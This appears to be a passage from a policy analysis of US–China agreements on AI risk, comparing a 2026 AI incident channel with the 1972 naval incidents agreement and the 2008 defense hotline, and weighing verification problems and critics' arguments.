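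Both measures therefore fall outside the agreements on AI risk. A government can deny a rival chips and still warn it about an escaped software agent, much as the United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade while keeping a hotline open. Chris McGuire, who favors tighter controls, agrees they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

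Disputes over technology could take over the talks, as they did in Geneva. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". The complaint was about market access, but the two governments had set up the mechanism less than a month earlier to exchange views on risks and benefits.

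### Why compliance is hard to see

Cold War arms control treaties limited things that other countries could count. A missile silo is large, takes months to build and shows up in satellite photographs. Later treaties also let inspectors visit bases. No US–China text on AI provides for inspections, and inspectors would struggle even if one did.

A software update can remove a drone's need for an operator's approval before it attacks, without changing how the drone looks. A government could show visitors the version that requires approval and keep the other for a war. Even if a military let inspectors read the code, the inspectors would need proof that every drone in the field runs it.

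The effect of the agreements would be hard to establish even without secrecy. If an inspector confirmed that Chinese officers approve every nuclear launch, the Lima statement might still have changed nothing, because China may already have had that rule in 2023. Showing an effect would require evidence that a government dropped a plan or added a safeguard because of the agreement. Such evidence usually appears in memoirs and archives decades later, if at all.

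Each government could provide partial evidence by publishing its rules on who must approve an attack. Records of target selection like those in the Senate draft would also let a military investigate its own errors. After an accident, officials could show the other government part of these records to support their claim that nobody had ordered the attack, though they would choose which part to show.

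### Warships in 1972 and a telephone in 2023

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns in mock attacks. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other, stop simulating attacks and signal their intentions, and it required each side to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. It did not limit either country's fleet or provide for inspectors.

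The rules were short, but American and Soviet naval officers met every year to go through complaints, and naval attachés passed on reports between meetings. In 1973 a protocol extended protection to civilian ships. The meetings mostly continued after détente collapsed. Dangerous encounters became less common, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The comparison is only partly encouraging for the AI dialogue. The naval agreement was binding, named specific maneuvers and included yearly reviews from the start. Most importantly, a captain could see whether the other ship had turned away.

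The United States and China have a less successful precedent of their own, a telephone line they opened between their defense ministries in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

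The line was working, but Beijing saw answering it as a political concession. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines because they think the lines encourage American forces to take risks near China.

| | Naval agreement, 1972 | Defense telephone line, 2008 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Named maneuvers at sea | Any military matter | "Incidents", which the published passages do not define |
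| Users | Naval officers and attachés | Defense ministers and senior officers | Not announced |
| Regular contact | A meeting every year | Calls by arrangement | One more exchange, then no published schedule |
| Can the other side see a failure? | Usually, from a nearby ship | Yes, when nobody takes the call | Not if a government hides an incident |

The AI channel would be harder to ignore if both governments used it routinely. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so a reply did not signal approval of anything. American and Chinese officials could similarly send each other a harmless report each week. That would not force either government to admit a real accident, but it would make silence during a crisis more noticeable.

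### Are the agreements worth having?

Supporters see the agreements as a foundation, because governments seldom accept detailed limits before they have agreed on a principle and learned who is responsible for it on the other side. *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection of analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a May assessment that the Beijing summit revealed little progress on AI. Four months later, the two governments published matching texts on a dialogue and an incident channel. The naval agreement also shows that a short set of rules can lead to lasting contacts between hostile powers.

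But two years after Lima, the governments have not jointly extended the sentence on nuclear weapons to early warning, advice or delegated launch. They could easily have repeated it in their declaration with Russia, but did not. Supporters of the agreements can fairly reply that two years is a short time in arms control, especially across a change of president, though this will be less convincing if no meeting of the AI dialogue is confirmed soon.

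MacCarthy and Schonander think seeking much more ambitious agreements would be a mistake. They want experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test for a few technical dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer anything in exchange for the other's restraint, and export controls would stay off the agenda. Red lines might come later, once the governments had restored some trust.

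This approach largely avoids the problem of verification. If Chinese testers learned a better way to detect whether a model can help design a pathogen, they would have their own reasons to use it, and Americans would not need to check that they did. The approach also avoids giving Beijing a bargaining chip. However, some tests reveal how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so the experts would still have to decide what to withhold. The proposal also leaves out most military uses of AI, where one country's mistake, such as a naval drone collision, could most directly start a war with the other.

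Skeptics doubt that unenforceable promises will restrain China at all. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief written for the conservative Heritage Foundation before the September summit, Harding (2026) argues that officials should judge such meetings by what China carries out, not by the number of agreements announced. He cites reports that China had been slow to buy soybeans and that a sale of Boeing aircraft was in trouble. If China falls short on purchases, which are easy to count, he has reason to be suspicious of guardrails that nobody can check. He also warns against giving up lasting advantages, such as chip controls, for temporary calm.

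The difference between the two political systems strengthens this argument. If the Pentagon broke a published rule on human judgment, it might face scrutiny from senators, journalists and its own lawyers, while a Chinese commander would face no comparable public scrutiny. The same statement could therefore restrain the United States more than China. Opponents of autonomous weapons have a different reason to be skeptical, because general statements about human involvement let both governments appear responsible while they build the weapons.

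The United States has given up little under the agreements so far. It tightened its chip rules before a summit, kept China's AI out of federal agencies and went ahead with its autonomous warfare command. Harding's warning about concessions applies better to a future bargain than to these texts. He is still right to judge agreements by whether they are implemented, and by that standard the better promises are those the other side can see being kept.

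For that reason, the next military agreement might do better to regulate how military systems behave rather than the software they run. For example, it could require uncrewed ships to keep a fixed distance from crewed ones and broadcast a signal that they are uncrewed. An officer on the nearest vessel could check both with radar and a radio, without knowing anything about the uncrewed ship's software.
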